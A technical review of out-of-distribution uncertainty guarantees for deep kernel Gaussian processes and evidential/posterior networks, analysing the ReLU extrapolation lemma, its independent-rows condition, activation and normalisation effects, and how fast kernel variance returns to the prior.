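# Theoretical guarantees for out-of-distribution uncertainty in deep kernel and evidential models

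## Deep kernel and evidential models, and what a guarantee would have to say

Deep kernel learning and evidential deep learning are two ways to attach a measure of uncertainty to a neural network's prediction. Both need only one pass through one network, so they take less computation than the usual alternatives, which are to train many networks and compare their answers (an ensemble) or to run one network many times with random units switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). Some models of both kinds also come with a theorem that, roughly, their uncertainty becomes high for inputs far from the training data. An ordinary classifier lacks this property and can give near-certain answers for inputs unlike anything in its training data. The theorem's usefulness depends on what "uncertainty", "high" and "far" mean in it.

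### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, so more data cannot reduce it, whereas epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that more data could reduce. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) illustrates the difference with the Iris dataset, which contains measurements of flowers from three species. On a plot of petal length against petal width, two of the species, versicolor and virginica, overlap. A flower in the overlap could belong to either, and this uncertainty is aleatoric because measuring a thousand more flowers would not remove it. The uncertainty is epistemic for a flower in an empty part of the plot, about equally far from all three clusters. The dataset has no flowers like it, and collecting a few would resolve the uncertainty about its species.

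A classifier that outputs only class probabilities can give equally uncertain predictions in both cases. Ulmer and colleagues tested an ensemble of 50 networks and a set of 50 dropout passes on the flower from the empty region, and both still favoured two of the species. An evidential network gave an almost uniform prediction. This is one test point on a toy dataset, so it illustrates the idea but is only weak evidence for it.

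Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either depending on the model and the features it uses. If another measurement separated versicolor from virginica, much of the uncertainty in their overlap would prove to have been epistemic.

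### Detection as a ranking

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data, such as a picture of a shoe given to a network trained on handwritten digits. Epistemic uncertainty is meant to be higher for such inputs. To test this, researchers mix ordinary test inputs with OOD ones, compute an uncertainty score for each, and measure how well the score ranks the OOD inputs above the rest. Gillis and Trappenberg give two measures as typical.

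AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC-PR is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the cutoff for flagging inputs is lowered from the highest uncertainty score. At each cutoff, precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of all OOD inputs that are flagged. Guessing gives an average AUC-PR of about the proportion of OOD inputs in the test set, so AUC-PR values are hard to compare between test sets with different proportions.

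Suppose four ordinary inputs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and two OOD inputs score 0.4 and 0.6. The OOD input scores higher in seven of the eight pairs of one OOD and one ordinary input, so AUC-ROC is 0.875. Ranking the inputs from highest score to lowest, precision is 1 at the first OOD input and 2/3 at the second. The average of these, a common way to compute AUC-PR, is 0.83.

Both numbers depend only on how the scores are ordered, so halving every score changes neither. A model whose uncertainty is tiny everywhere can therefore reach a perfect AUC-ROC. A model whose uncertainty does rise to its maximum on inputs far from the training data can still do badly on the OOD inputs in a particular benchmark.

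### Gaussian processes on learned features

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Rasmussen and Williams, in the chapter *Regression* of their textbook on the subject, define it as a collection of random variables of which any finite number have a joint Gaussian distribution. Each variable is the value of the unknown function at one input. A kernel k(x, x′) fixes the covariance between the values at two inputs. The most familiar one is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

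k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²),

which is near 1 for inputs close together and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the length-scale ℓ. Once the model has training data, its variance at a new input x is

k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ kₓ.

Here kₓ is the vector of covariances between x and the training inputs, K is the matrix of covariances among the training inputs, and σ² is the variance of the observation noise. The term k(x, x) is the prior variance at x, before the model is conditioned on data. Conditioning never increases this variance, so k(x, x) is also an upper bound on the posterior variance.

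With a single noise-free training point and the RBF kernel, the variance formula reduces to 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²), where d is the distance to that point and ℓ is the length-scale. The variance is 0 at the point, 0.63 one length-scale away and 0.98 two length-scales away. Uncertainty therefore grows with distance by construction, and we can calculate the distance at which it becomes high.

The kernel's weakness is its reliance on distance, since the straight-line distance between the pixel values of two raw images has little to do with what the images show. Wilson, Salakhutdinov and colleagues therefore applied the kernel to learned features in *Deep Kernel Learning* (2015). An encoder, the part of the network that produces these features, turns each input x into a feature vector z = f(x), and the kernel becomes k(f(x), f(x′)). They trained the encoder's weights and the kernel's parameters together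 by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the Gaussian process assigns to the observed outputs. The thesis *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) traces the first model of this type to Salakhutdinov and Hinton in 2007.

The computation for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of training points. Scalable versions reduce it by using inducing points, a small set of points that stands in for the training data. Wilson and colleagues placed theirs on a regular grid, and later models learn their locations in feature space.

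When the kernel acts on features, the variance depends on the distance between features. If the encoder maps an unfamiliar input close to a familiar one, the variance is low when it should be high. *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025) describes deep kernel models as notoriously prone to this feature collapse, with overconfident epistemic uncertainty as the result. The problem was already well known in the field, and the paper cites several earlier papers on it.

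### Evidential networks

An evidential classifier outputs a distribution over class probabilities instead of the probabilities alone. This is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter αₖ for each of K classes. The parameters behave like counts. With three classes, the parameters (1, 1, 1) make every combination of class probabilities equally likely, and each observed example of a class adds one to that class's parameter. If S is the sum of the parameters, the expected probability of class k is αₖ/S. The evidence is S − K, the number of imaginary observations on which the prediction rests. Vacuity, K/S, measures how much evidence is missing.

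| Parameters | Evidence | Expected probabilities | Standard deviation of the first | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| (2, 1.2, 1.2) | 1.4 | 0.45, 0.27, 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| (10, 10, 10) | 27 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| (28, 1, 1) | 27 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

*A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the two middle rows as examples. Both (1, 1, 1) and (10, 10, 10) predict a probability of one third for each class. The first prediction is based on no observations, as with the flower in the empty region, while the second is based on 27 evenly divided observations, as with a flower in an overlap.

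*Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019) does the same for regression, using a distribution over the unknown mean and variance of the outcome. The distribution's parameters again count "virtual observations".

Evidential models split into two families according to where the evidence comes from. In a loss-trained evidential network, the network outputs the evidence directly and learns it only through its training loss. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced the final softmax layer with one that outputs non-negative evidence for each class, and set each αₖ to that evidence plus one. Their loss adds up the squared error of the expected probabilities, the variance of the Dirichlet distribution and a penalty on evidence for wrong classes. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses the vacuity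 of such a network as its score for OOD detection. However, every term in the loss is computed at a training input, so the loss does not directly constrain the evidence that the fitted function produces elsewhere.

Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, made that complaint about networks that output Dirichlet parameters directly. On unseen inputs the parameters can take any value, and the evidence summed over all possible inputs can far exceed the number of training examples. Their posterior network instead ties evidence to density. An encoder maps the input to a low-dimensional feature z. For each class, a normalizing flow (an invertible network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one) estimates the probability density of that class's features. The evidence for a class is its number of training examples multiplied by its density at z. Since each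 density integrates to one, the total evidence over the feature space equals the size of the training set, so training that raises evidence in one region must lower it in others.

*Natural Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues, 2021) simplified the design to a single density, p. The evidence is n = N·p(z), where N is a fixed budget. A separate linear layer makes a prediction from z, and the model averages that prediction with a fixed prior, weighting each by its evidence. When n is near zero, the result is close to the prior.

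Model names are inconsistent across this literature. Ulmer and colleagues call the network of Sensoy and colleagues a prior network, while Gao and colleagues count it as a type of posterior network. Malinin and Gales also use the name Prior Networks for their own models, which learn to be uncertain from OOD examples supplied during training. For a guarantee, the important distinction is whether a normalised density or the loss alone controls the evidence. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026) make the same distinction in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*. They attribute systematic overconfidence on OOD inputs to the standard loss-trained design, and their remedy is again to estimate a density separately.

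### Three meanings of "far from the data"

"High uncertainty far from the training data" can mean at least three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

**A limit along a ray.** A ray guarantee means that, as a factor δ grows without bound, the uncertainty at the scaled input δx approaches the value it would have with no data. For a Gaussian process, that value is the prior variance. For a posterior network, it is the prior with no added evidence. The limit doesn't specify how large δ must be for the uncertainty to be high, which might happen at δ = 3 or only at δ = 1,000,000,000. The uncertainty might also fall before it rises.

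This is a serious gap for images. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with values between 0 and 1, is a list of 784 numbers and lies at most 28 from the origin. Multiplying an image by δ makes it brighter, and once the brightest pixel passes 1 the result is no longer a valid image. A ray guarantee can hold even if the uncertainty becomes high only beyond that point.

**Growth with distance at finite range.** This claim gives a lower bound on the uncertainty at distance d from the data. The one-point Gaussian process above satisfies it, but a deep kernel model may not, because the encoder can shrink the distance to almost nothing before the kernel is applied. In one experiment, Amini and colleagues trained a network on a noisy cubic curve between −4 and 4 and tested it out to ±6. Its epistemic uncertainty rose outside the training interval, but this result covers only one curve and doesn't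 establish a bound.

**Detection of inputs from another source.** The claim here is that OOD inputs score higher than ordinary ones, regardless of distance. Images of digits and shoes, both 28 by 28 pixels, lie within the same bounded range of valid pixel values. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, another common benchmark pair, are both sets of small colour photographs, but their categories differ.

The logical links between the three are weak. Growth with distance implies the ray guarantee if the bound rises all the way to the no-data value, but the ray guarantee does not imply growth with distance. Neither ensures detection unless OOD inputs are far from the training data, and in-distribution inputs are not, in the space where the model measures distance. A model can also detect OOD inputs well on a benchmark and still be wrongly confident as the distance from the data goes to infinity.

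### Where the joint claim comes from

The proofs for deep kernel learning and posterior networks establish the ray guarantee. Both model families appear in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake, Kochenderfer and Günnemann, 2022). One of the paper's requirements is that epistemic uncertainty should be greater in environments very different from the training environment. The paper combines a standard agent with each of four uncertainty methods: dropout, ensembles, deep kernel learning and a posterior network. It finds no guarantee of meaningful uncertainty at extreme inputs for dropout and ensembles, but offers theorems for the other two methods in an appendix.

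The deep kernel theorem states that the variance at δx tends to the prior variance as δ goes to infinity. It covers the RBF, Matérn and rational quadratic kernels. The posterior network theorem, which the appendix credits to the *Natural Posterior Network* paper, states that the density at the feature of δx and the evidence both tend to zero in the same limit. Both theorems hold for almost any x, and both assume that the encoder is built from ReLU units (which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise) and that the slope matrix of each of its linear pieces has linearly independent rows. The posterior network theorem also needs a density with bounded derivatives.

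The body of the paper states the result more loosely, saying that epistemic uncertainty "increases far from training data". It then presents high detection scores on states made of random noise as consistent with the theory, but those scores measure how inputs are ranked, while the theorem describes a limit. Gillis and Trappenberg likewise write that posterior networks remove the overconfidence of Dirichlet models on far-OOD inputs. The theorem supports this claim only as δ goes to infinity and does not, by itself, establish it for any particular input.

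The paper also uses "evidential" for more models than its proof covers. Its summary table lists "Evidential Networks" as a class as capable of OOD detection, but the theorem requires the density model, which loss-trained networks such as those of Sensoy and colleagues and Amini and colleagues lack.

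## What a ReLU encoder does to inputs far from the origin

The proofs for deep kernel learning and posterior networks share a lemma about the encoder alone, that the feature vector f(δx) goes to infinity as the factor δ grows. Each proof then adds a step about how a kernel or a density behaves at distant features. That step depends on the lemma, because if f(δx) were the same at δ = 1,000 as at δ = 1, the uncertainty would be the same too.

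### The lemma, step by step

Call a ReLU unit "on" when its weighted sum of inputs, including an offset, is positive, and "off" otherwise. Take an input and note which units are on. For every other input with the same pattern, each ReLU simply multiplies its sum by 1 or by 0, and the whole network reduces to a chain of matrix multiplications and additions. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, write the result out. If W₁ to W_{L+1} are the weight matrices and Σ₁ to Σ_L are diagonal matrices that hold the ones and zeros, then f(x) = Vx + a, with slope matrix

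V = W_{L+1} Σ_L W_L ⋯ Σ₁ W₁.

The offset a combines the layers' own offsets in a similar way. Both V and a stay fixed as long as the pattern does.

The inputs that share an activation pattern form a region. Each unit contributes one linear inequality (its sum is positive, or it is not), so the region is an intersection of half-spaces and therefore convex. A network with N units has at most 2ᴺ patterns, so the number of regions is finite, though it can be very large.

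Now follow the ray δx outward from the origin. Because a region is convex, the ray cannot leave it and come back: if the points at δ = 2 and δ = 5 both lie in the region, so does everything between them. Each region therefore meets the ray in a single interval or not at all. Finitely many intervals cover the whole ray, which is infinitely long, so one of them must be infinitely long. Beyond some value δ*, then, the ray stays in one region for good, and there

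f(δx) = δVx + a.

The length of this vector lies between δ‖Vx‖ − ‖a‖ and δ‖Vx‖ + ‖a‖, where V belongs to the region in which the ray ends. If Vx is not zero, the features go to infinity in proportion to δ. If Vx is zero, f(δx) equals the constant a for every δ above δ*.

The same inequality guarantees that the features lie at least R from the origin once δ exceeds both δ* and (R + ‖a‖)/‖Vx‖. With R = 10 and ‖a‖ = 2, the second threshold is 4 if ‖Vx‖ = 3, and 4,000 if ‖Vx‖ = 0.003. The lemma bounds neither δ* nor ‖Vx‖, so it puts no limit on how large δ may need to be.

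Some evidence suggests that δ* is often small. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out that a finite number of regions implies only that a ReLU network eventually becomes linear. For idealised two-layer networks, with infinite width and infinitely small training steps, they proved that the slope along a ray approaches its final value with an error that shrinks like 1/δ. They also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths and fitted straight lines to the outputs just outside the training range. R² was above 0.99 every time. However, these networks learned to predict a number with a squared-error loss, whereas the encoders here are trained together with a Gaussian process or a density. A small δ* also doesn't help if ‖Vx‖ is tiny.

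*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) discusses experiments by Kang and colleagues on eight datasets with shifted inputs. As the inputs became less like the training data, the networks' outputs tended to drift towards a constant, roughly the best prediction one could make without looking at the input. This suggests that growth at infinity is a poor guide to how high-dimensional networks behave on the unfamiliar inputs they meet in practice. It doesn't contradict the lemma, because the experiments didn't scale inputs by an unbounded factor, and some of the networks may have contained layers that the lemma excludes.

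### The same lemma makes ordinary classifiers overconfident

Hein and colleagues used the lemma to prove that an ordinary classifier can become arbitrarily confident far from the origin. The classifier's last layer outputs one score per class, and the softmax function converts these scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Beyond δ*, the score of class k is δ(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ is the k-th row of V. If vₖ·x is larger for one class than for all others, that class's lead grows linearly with δ, and its probability tends to 1.

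If two classes have equal offsets and one class's lead in score grows by 0.5 per unit of δ, that class has a probability of 62% at δ = 1, 99.3% at δ = 10 and 99.995% at δ = 20. The argument holds even if the input resembles neither class. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all scores by a constant, only makes the probability approach 100% more slowly as δ grows.

The theorem holds for almost every x as long as no region's V has two identical rows, because identical rows could leave two classes tied for the highest score. It also requires an unbounded input space, so it does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore ran a version of the scaling experiment that forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, and found that ordinary networks could still be more than 95% confident.

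Their remedy was to train on noise images as well, penalising the highest confidence the network gave in a small neighbourhood of each one. An ordinary digit classifier was up to 99.60% confident about greyscale photographs of animals and vehicles. The retrained one averaged close to 10%, which is chance for ten classes, though a few images reached as much as 40%. This is a large improvement within the range of valid images, but the retrained classifier is still a ReLU network, so the theorem still applies to it outside that range.

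By contrast, Hein and colleagues proved that a classifier built from radial basis functions centred on the training points predicts almost equal probabilities for all classes far from the data. A deep kernel model applies a similar distance-based component to the output of a ReLU encoder. The linear growth that makes a softmax classifier overconfident is necessary for the proof here, because it moves the features away from the inducing points, and the kernel decays with that distance.

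### Testing the independent-rows condition

Both uncertainty theorems require independent rows, meaning that no row of V is a linear combination of the others. The two papers call this realistic for trained networks and cite Hein and colleagues in support. But the condition that Hein and colleagues describe as very weak requires only that no two rows are identical. The rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) meet that condition but are not independent, because the third is the sum of the first two. Hein and colleagues add that nobody knows how to enforce even their weaker condition during training.

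Independent rows are not necessary in the lemma for the features to diverge for almost every x. It is enough that V ≠ 0 in the regions where rays end. When V ≠ 0, the inputs with Vx = 0 form a subspace of lower dimension than the input space, so they have zero volume, just as a line in a plane has no area. There are finitely many regions, so the exceptional inputs from all of them together also have zero volume.

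A two-input encoder shows the difference. Let z = (ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂)). Its four regions are the four quadrants of the plane.

| Signs of x₁, x₂ | Rows of V | Independent rows? | f(δx) | Features diverge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Yes | (δx₁, δx₂) | Yes |
| +, − | (1, 0) and (0, 0) | No | (δx₁, 0) | Yes |
| −, + | (0, 0) and (0, 1) | No | (0, δx₂) | Yes |
| −, − | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | No | (0, 0) | No |

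The condition fails in three quadrants, but the conclusion fails only in the quadrant where both coordinates are negative. Every input there has the same features as the origin, so a Gaussian process on those features is exactly as certain about (−1,000,000, −1,000,000) as about (−1, −1).

Many fully connected ReLU networks must have such a dead region. Suppose the first layer has no more units than there are inputs, and the units' weight vectors are linearly independent. Then some direction x gives every unit a weighted sum of exactly −1, because the corresponding linear system has a solution. Far enough along that ray, every first-layer unit is off regardless of its offset, and the same is true for all nearby directions. The features are constant there, so V is zero and the requirement of independent rows in every region fails, however the network was trained.

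The affected share of directions is usually tiny, though. With random weights distributed symmetrically around zero, each unit is off along a given direction with probability one half, so 64 units are all off with probability 2⁻⁶⁴. Training could change this probability. It is safer to state the lemma for each direction separately, with the condition Vx ≠ 0, than to assume something about all regions.

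### Feature dimension and input dimension

The effect of the independent-rows condition also depends on whether there are fewer or more features than input dimensions. By the rank-nullity theorem, the null space of V (the inputs with Vx = 0) is a subspace whose dimension is D minus the rank of V. The rank is the number of independent rows, which equals the number of independent columns.

Suppose first that H is smaller than D, as in almost any image model. If the rows of V are independent, V has rank H and a null space of dimension D − H. One step in the proof by Charpentier and colleagues for reinforcement learning is therefore wrong as written. They infer Vx ≠ 0 from x ≠ 0 and the independence of V's rows, but any non-zero x in the null space is a counterexample. The lemma still holds because divergence is stated only for almost every x, and the null space has zero volume.

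In the appendix to *Natural Posterior Network*, Charpentier and colleagues make a stronger version of the slip. They remark that if the rows are independent, the null space shrinks to zero, so the network's output depends on every input pixel. But a zero null space requires independent columns, which give rank D, and independent rows give that rank only when H = D. The remark also ties the null space too closely to single pixels. The output of the one-row matrix V = (1, −1) depends on both inputs, but raising both by the same amount leaves it unchanged.

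If H is larger than D, V cannot have H independent rows, whatever the weights, because its rank is at most D. This is the case in the reinforcement learning experiments by Charpentier and colleagues. Their main experiments used 64 features for the deep kernel model and 16 for the posterior network. The inputs were states from three simulated control tasks, with four numbers per state in CartPole, six in Acrobot, and eight in LunarLander.

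| Model and data | D | H | Can the rows be independent? | Smallest possible null space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep kernel model, three control tasks | 4, 6, 8 | 64 | No | 0 |
| Posterior network, three control tasks | 4, 6, 8 | 16 | No | 0 |
| Natural posterior network, concrete strength | 8 | 4 to 32 | Only if H is 4 or 8 | 4 if H = 4, otherwise 0 |
| Natural posterior network, motor faults | 48 | 4 to 32 | Yes | 16 |
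| Natural posterior network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 4 to 32 | Yes | 3,040 |

As stated, the two theorems don't apply to any of the main models in the accompanying experiments. Their condition can easily be replaced with V ≠ 0, which serves the same purpose and can hold for any H and D. However, the high detection scores on those tasks don't show that the stated condition is realistic, because those models didn't satisfy it.

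The null spaces at the bottom of the table matter more in practice. A random ray has zero probability of lying exactly in one, but it can easily lie close. For CIFAR-10 with 32 features, a random direction has on average only about 1% of its squared length (32/3,072), or about a tenth of its length, outside the null space. The component inside the null space has no effect on Vx. An input can also move a long way along the null space within one region without any change in its features, which is one way feature collapse can arise.

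Unlike the theorem, the experiments with natural posterior networks use encoders with leaky ReLU units, which multiply a negative sum by a small positive number instead of replacing it with zero. With a multiplier of 0.01, V in the dead quadrant of the example becomes 0.01 times the identity matrix, so the features diverge there too, but a hundred times more slowly than in the opposite quadrant. For a fully connected leaky network, each entry of V is a polynomial in the weights, and no on-off pattern makes that polynomial zero for all weights. V can therefore be zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. Switching to leaky units removes the dead regions with almost no drawback, but it cannot make the features grow quickly.

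### Which architectures the lemma covers

The proof requires a function that is affine on each of finitely many convex regions. Hein and colleagues list the layers that preserve this form: fully connected and convolutional layers, residual and other skip connections, average and max pooling, and ReLU or leaky ReLU activations. These cover many classical image networks.

Charpentier and colleagues placed batch normalisation directly after the encoder in both of their models. This does not affect the guarantee at test time. The layer subtracts a stored mean from each feature, divides by a stored standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. These numbers are all fixed, so the layer is affine and only rescales the rows of V. In training mode, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch, and an extreme input inflates both. In a batch of 64, no normalised value can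 exceed √63, about 7.9, before the learned scale and shift, so a model left in training mode by mistake would lose the guarantee.

The proof doesn't directly cover GELU, the usual activation in transformers, because GELU is smooth and the network therefore has no affine pieces. GELU outputs t·Φ(t), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. This is close to ReLU when t is far from zero. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) shows that GELU(δt)/δ tends to ReLU(t) as δ grows, and that the same is true of the related activation SiLU, also called Swish.

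GELU(t) never differs from ReLU(t) by more than 0.17. Replacing every activation in a GELU encoder with ReLU, while keeping the weights, therefore introduces an error of at most 0.17 per unit at each layer. Later layers multiply earlier errors by fixed weights, so the two encoders' features differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the input. Along any ray, one encoder's features grow without bound exactly when the other's do. The criterion is again Vx ≠ 0, with V taken from the ReLU version. The same argument holds for SiLU, with a bound of 0.28. The constant can be large in a deep network, so the growth may become apparent only farther from the origin.

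Small trained networks behave as this predicts. Rocha and colleagues fitted GELU networks with one hidden layer to the curve x² between −3 and 3, then tested them far outside that interval. At 200 and −200, where the true value is 40,000, a network with 64 units returned about 1,100 and 1,180, so its output was growing linearly on both sides. Fourteen of 15 networks did the same. In the remaining network, training happened to leave every unit with a positive input weight, so all the units switched off for large negative inputs and the output settled at a constant on that side, as in the dead quadrant.

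The lemma fails for bounded activations. The outputs of tanh lie between −1 and 1, so a vector of 64 tanh outputs is never more than 8 from the origin. Unless a skip connection bypasses it, a bounded layer earlier in the network also keeps the features bounded, because the later layers only receive inputs from a bounded set. Scaling each feature vector to unit length, which is common when a model compares features by their angle, keeps any two feature vectors within a distance of 2.

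Unlike batch normalisation, layer normalisation belongs with these. It subtracts the mean of each input's own features and divides by their standard deviation. With H features, the result always has length √H (8 for 64 features) before any learned scale and shift. As δ grows, the offset a becomes negligible next to δVx and the factor δ cancels. Unless the entries of Vx are all equal, the features therefore converge to the normalised version of Vx, which depends on the input's direction but not on its distance from the origin.

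Ziomek and colleagues proved that in infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the prediction, averaged over random initial weights, bounded over all inputs. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make this average unbounded. They also proved that no single bound holds for all the weight settings that fit the training data equally well. This last result doesn't make the lemma hold, because the lemma concerns one trained encoder with fixed weights.

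Layer normalisation removes the encoder property on which the uncertainty theorems rest, but it can improve accuracy outside the training range. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on proteins with a small surface area to predict a structural property, then tested them on larger proteins. Networks with layer normalisation reached an R² of 0.50 on the larger proteins, compared with 0.31 for the network without it, while all of them scored about 0.6 on the smaller ones.

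Standard transformers end with a layer normalisation, which keeps their output features bounded, so the lemma fails for those features. In many of them, though, each block applies the earlier normalisations only to a copy of a running vector, computes a bounded term from the copy, and adds that term to the running vector. In a vision transformer of this type, the running vector for an image patch is a linear function of the scaled pixels plus bounded terms, so it diverges unless the linear part is zero. Features averaged over patches before the last normalisation can therefore go to infinity. Many vision transformers instead take their features from a class token, an extra vector that starts from a learned constant, and these features stay bounded even before the last normalisation. The scaling argument doesn't apply to a language model that reads text, because its inputs are tokens from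 a finite vocabulary, which can't be multiplied by δ.

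## Why a Gaussian process on learned features returns to its prior variance

For almost every input x, the features of δx go to infinity as δ grows. Charpentier and colleagues also need a kernel that falls to zero with distance, as the RBF, Matérn and rational quadratic kernels in their theorem do. These kernels depend only on the distance between two feature vectors, so the prior variance is k(0, 0) everywhere. They prove that the variance at f(δx) converges to this value for any finite number of inducing points z₁, …, z_M.

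### The proof

The inducing points do not depend on the input. By the triangle inequality, the distance from z to the inducing point z_j is at least ‖z‖ − ‖z_j‖. As ‖z‖ goes to infinity, all M distances therefore go to infinity, and all M covariances k(z, z_j) go to zero. Let k_z be the vector of these covariances and K the matrix of covariances among the inducing points.

Most scalable deep kernel models use a sparse variational Gaussian process, which doesn't condition on the training outputs directly. It keeps a Gaussian distribution over the function's values at the inducing points, with a covariance matrix S that training adjusts. The variance at z is then

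k(z, z) − k_zᵀ K⁻¹ (K − S) K⁻¹ k_z.

The matrix A between the two vectors does not depend on z. Its norm ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, so the subtracted term is at most ‖A‖·‖k_z‖² in size. This bound goes to zero, leaving only k(z, z). Charpentier and colleagues write the matrix as C and never define it, but the argument works for any fixed matrix.

They write that uncertainty becomes high as the length of the state vector goes to infinity, but the proof only covers limits along a fixed ray. For example, an encoder with the two features ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₁) ignores the second coordinate. Along every ray with x₁ ≠ 0, its features diverge and the theorem applies. The inputs (1, t) also go to infinity as t grows, but their features are always (1, 0), so the variance never changes.

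### What the data contribute

The training data affect the encoder's weights, the kernel's parameters, the inducing points and S. The proof treats all of these as fixed and places almost no conditions on them. It therefore holds for random inducing points, for any S, and for an untrained model, as long as the features diverge.

For example, with a single inducing point, a prior variance of 1 and a variance s at the inducing point, the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − s)·k(d)², where d is the distance to that point. For the RBF kernel with a length-scale of 1, it gives the following values.

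| Variance s at the inducing point | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (value known exactly) | 0 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 1 (nothing learned) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (badly fitted) | 2 | 1.37 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

All three models satisfy the theorem. The second has the same variance everywhere, so its variance is useless for detection. The third has higher variance near the inducing point than far from it, and would rank OOD inputs below ordinary ones. Its variance can exceed the prior variance because S is a free parameter, whereas conditioning a Gaussian process exactly on data never raises the variance above the prior. With Gaussian noise, the best S never exceeds K (K − S has no negative eigenvalues), so a fully trained model avoids the third case.

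The second case is a common starting point. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) presents a deep kernel model called DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), which initialises S at the identity matrix. DUE also uses whitening, a change of coordinates that makes the prior covariance K at the inducing points the identity. S therefore starts equal to K, and the variance starts at the prior variance at every input. Training then has to lower the variance where there are data.

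A useful detector needs low uncertainty near the data and high uncertainty away from them, but the theorem guarantees only the second. In the reinforcement learning experiments by Charpentier and colleagues, the deep kernel model's epistemic uncertainty about its own training environment did not settle to a lower level during training. Of the four methods, only the posterior network's uncertainty fell.

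When a Gaussian process uses inducing points, its variance returns to the prior far from those points, even where there is training data. For CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort and colleagues used 10 inducing points, starting them at the centres of ten clusters in the features of 1,000 training images. Using 1,000 inducing points made no significant difference to accuracy (95.5% against 95.6%). But with only 10, a training image whose features lie far from all of them would get nearly the prior variance, as if it had not been in the training set.

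The data also influence the limit because in DUE, as in most deep kernel models, the prior variance is itself a trained parameter. If training sets it to 0.01, the variance tends to 0.01. This doesn't affect how a single Gaussian process ranks inputs, but the variance would never reach a fixed alarm threshold of, say, 0.5.

### How fast the variance returns

The rate depends heavily on the kernel. The rational quadratic kernel is

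k(d) = (1 + d²/2αℓ²)^(−α),

where the shape parameter α controls how quickly it decays. It approaches the RBF kernel as α grows. The Matérn kernels are a family of exponentially decaying kernels for rougher functions. The table assumes one noise-free inducing point, a length-scale of 1 and a prior variance of 1, so that the variance is 1 − k(d)².

| Kernel | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | Distance for 99% of prior | Distance for 99.99% of prior |
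|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.9999 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Matérn-3/2 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.999 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Rational quadratic, α = 1 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 4.2 | 14.1 |

At distance d, the variance falls short of the prior variance by exp(−d²) for the RBF kernel. For the rational quadratic kernel with α = 1, the shortfall is close to 4/d⁴ at large distances, so it shrinks far more slowly. It shrinks even more slowly with a smaller α. With α = 0.1, the variance is only 0.71 at a distance of 10 and 0.95 at a distance of 1,000. Charpentier and colleagues tried all three kernels and used the rational quadratic, which has the slowest return, for their main experiments.

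These distances are in feature space, measured in length-scales. Far along a ray, the feature distance is roughly δ‖Vx‖. If ‖Vx‖ is 0.003 and the length-scale is 1, the variance reaches 99% of its prior value at a δ of about 700 with the RBF kernel and 1,400 with the rational quadratic. Both values of δ increase in proportion to the length-scale. Van Amersfoort and colleagues initialize the length-scale to the average distance between the features of two training points, and then train it. At that initial value, an input two length-scales from an inducing point is twice as far from it as typical training points are from each other.

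Several inducing points can slow the return further, even with the RBF kernel. Points close together fix the function's slope and curvature as well as its value, and functions drawn from an RBF Gaussian process are so smooth that this helps predict them some distance away. When n noise-free points are packed very tightly on a line, the variance at distance d along that line is the probability that a Poisson variable with mean d² is at least n. At d = 3, the variance is 0.9999 with one point, as in the table, but 0.41 with ten. With ten points, it reaches 0.9998 at d = 5.

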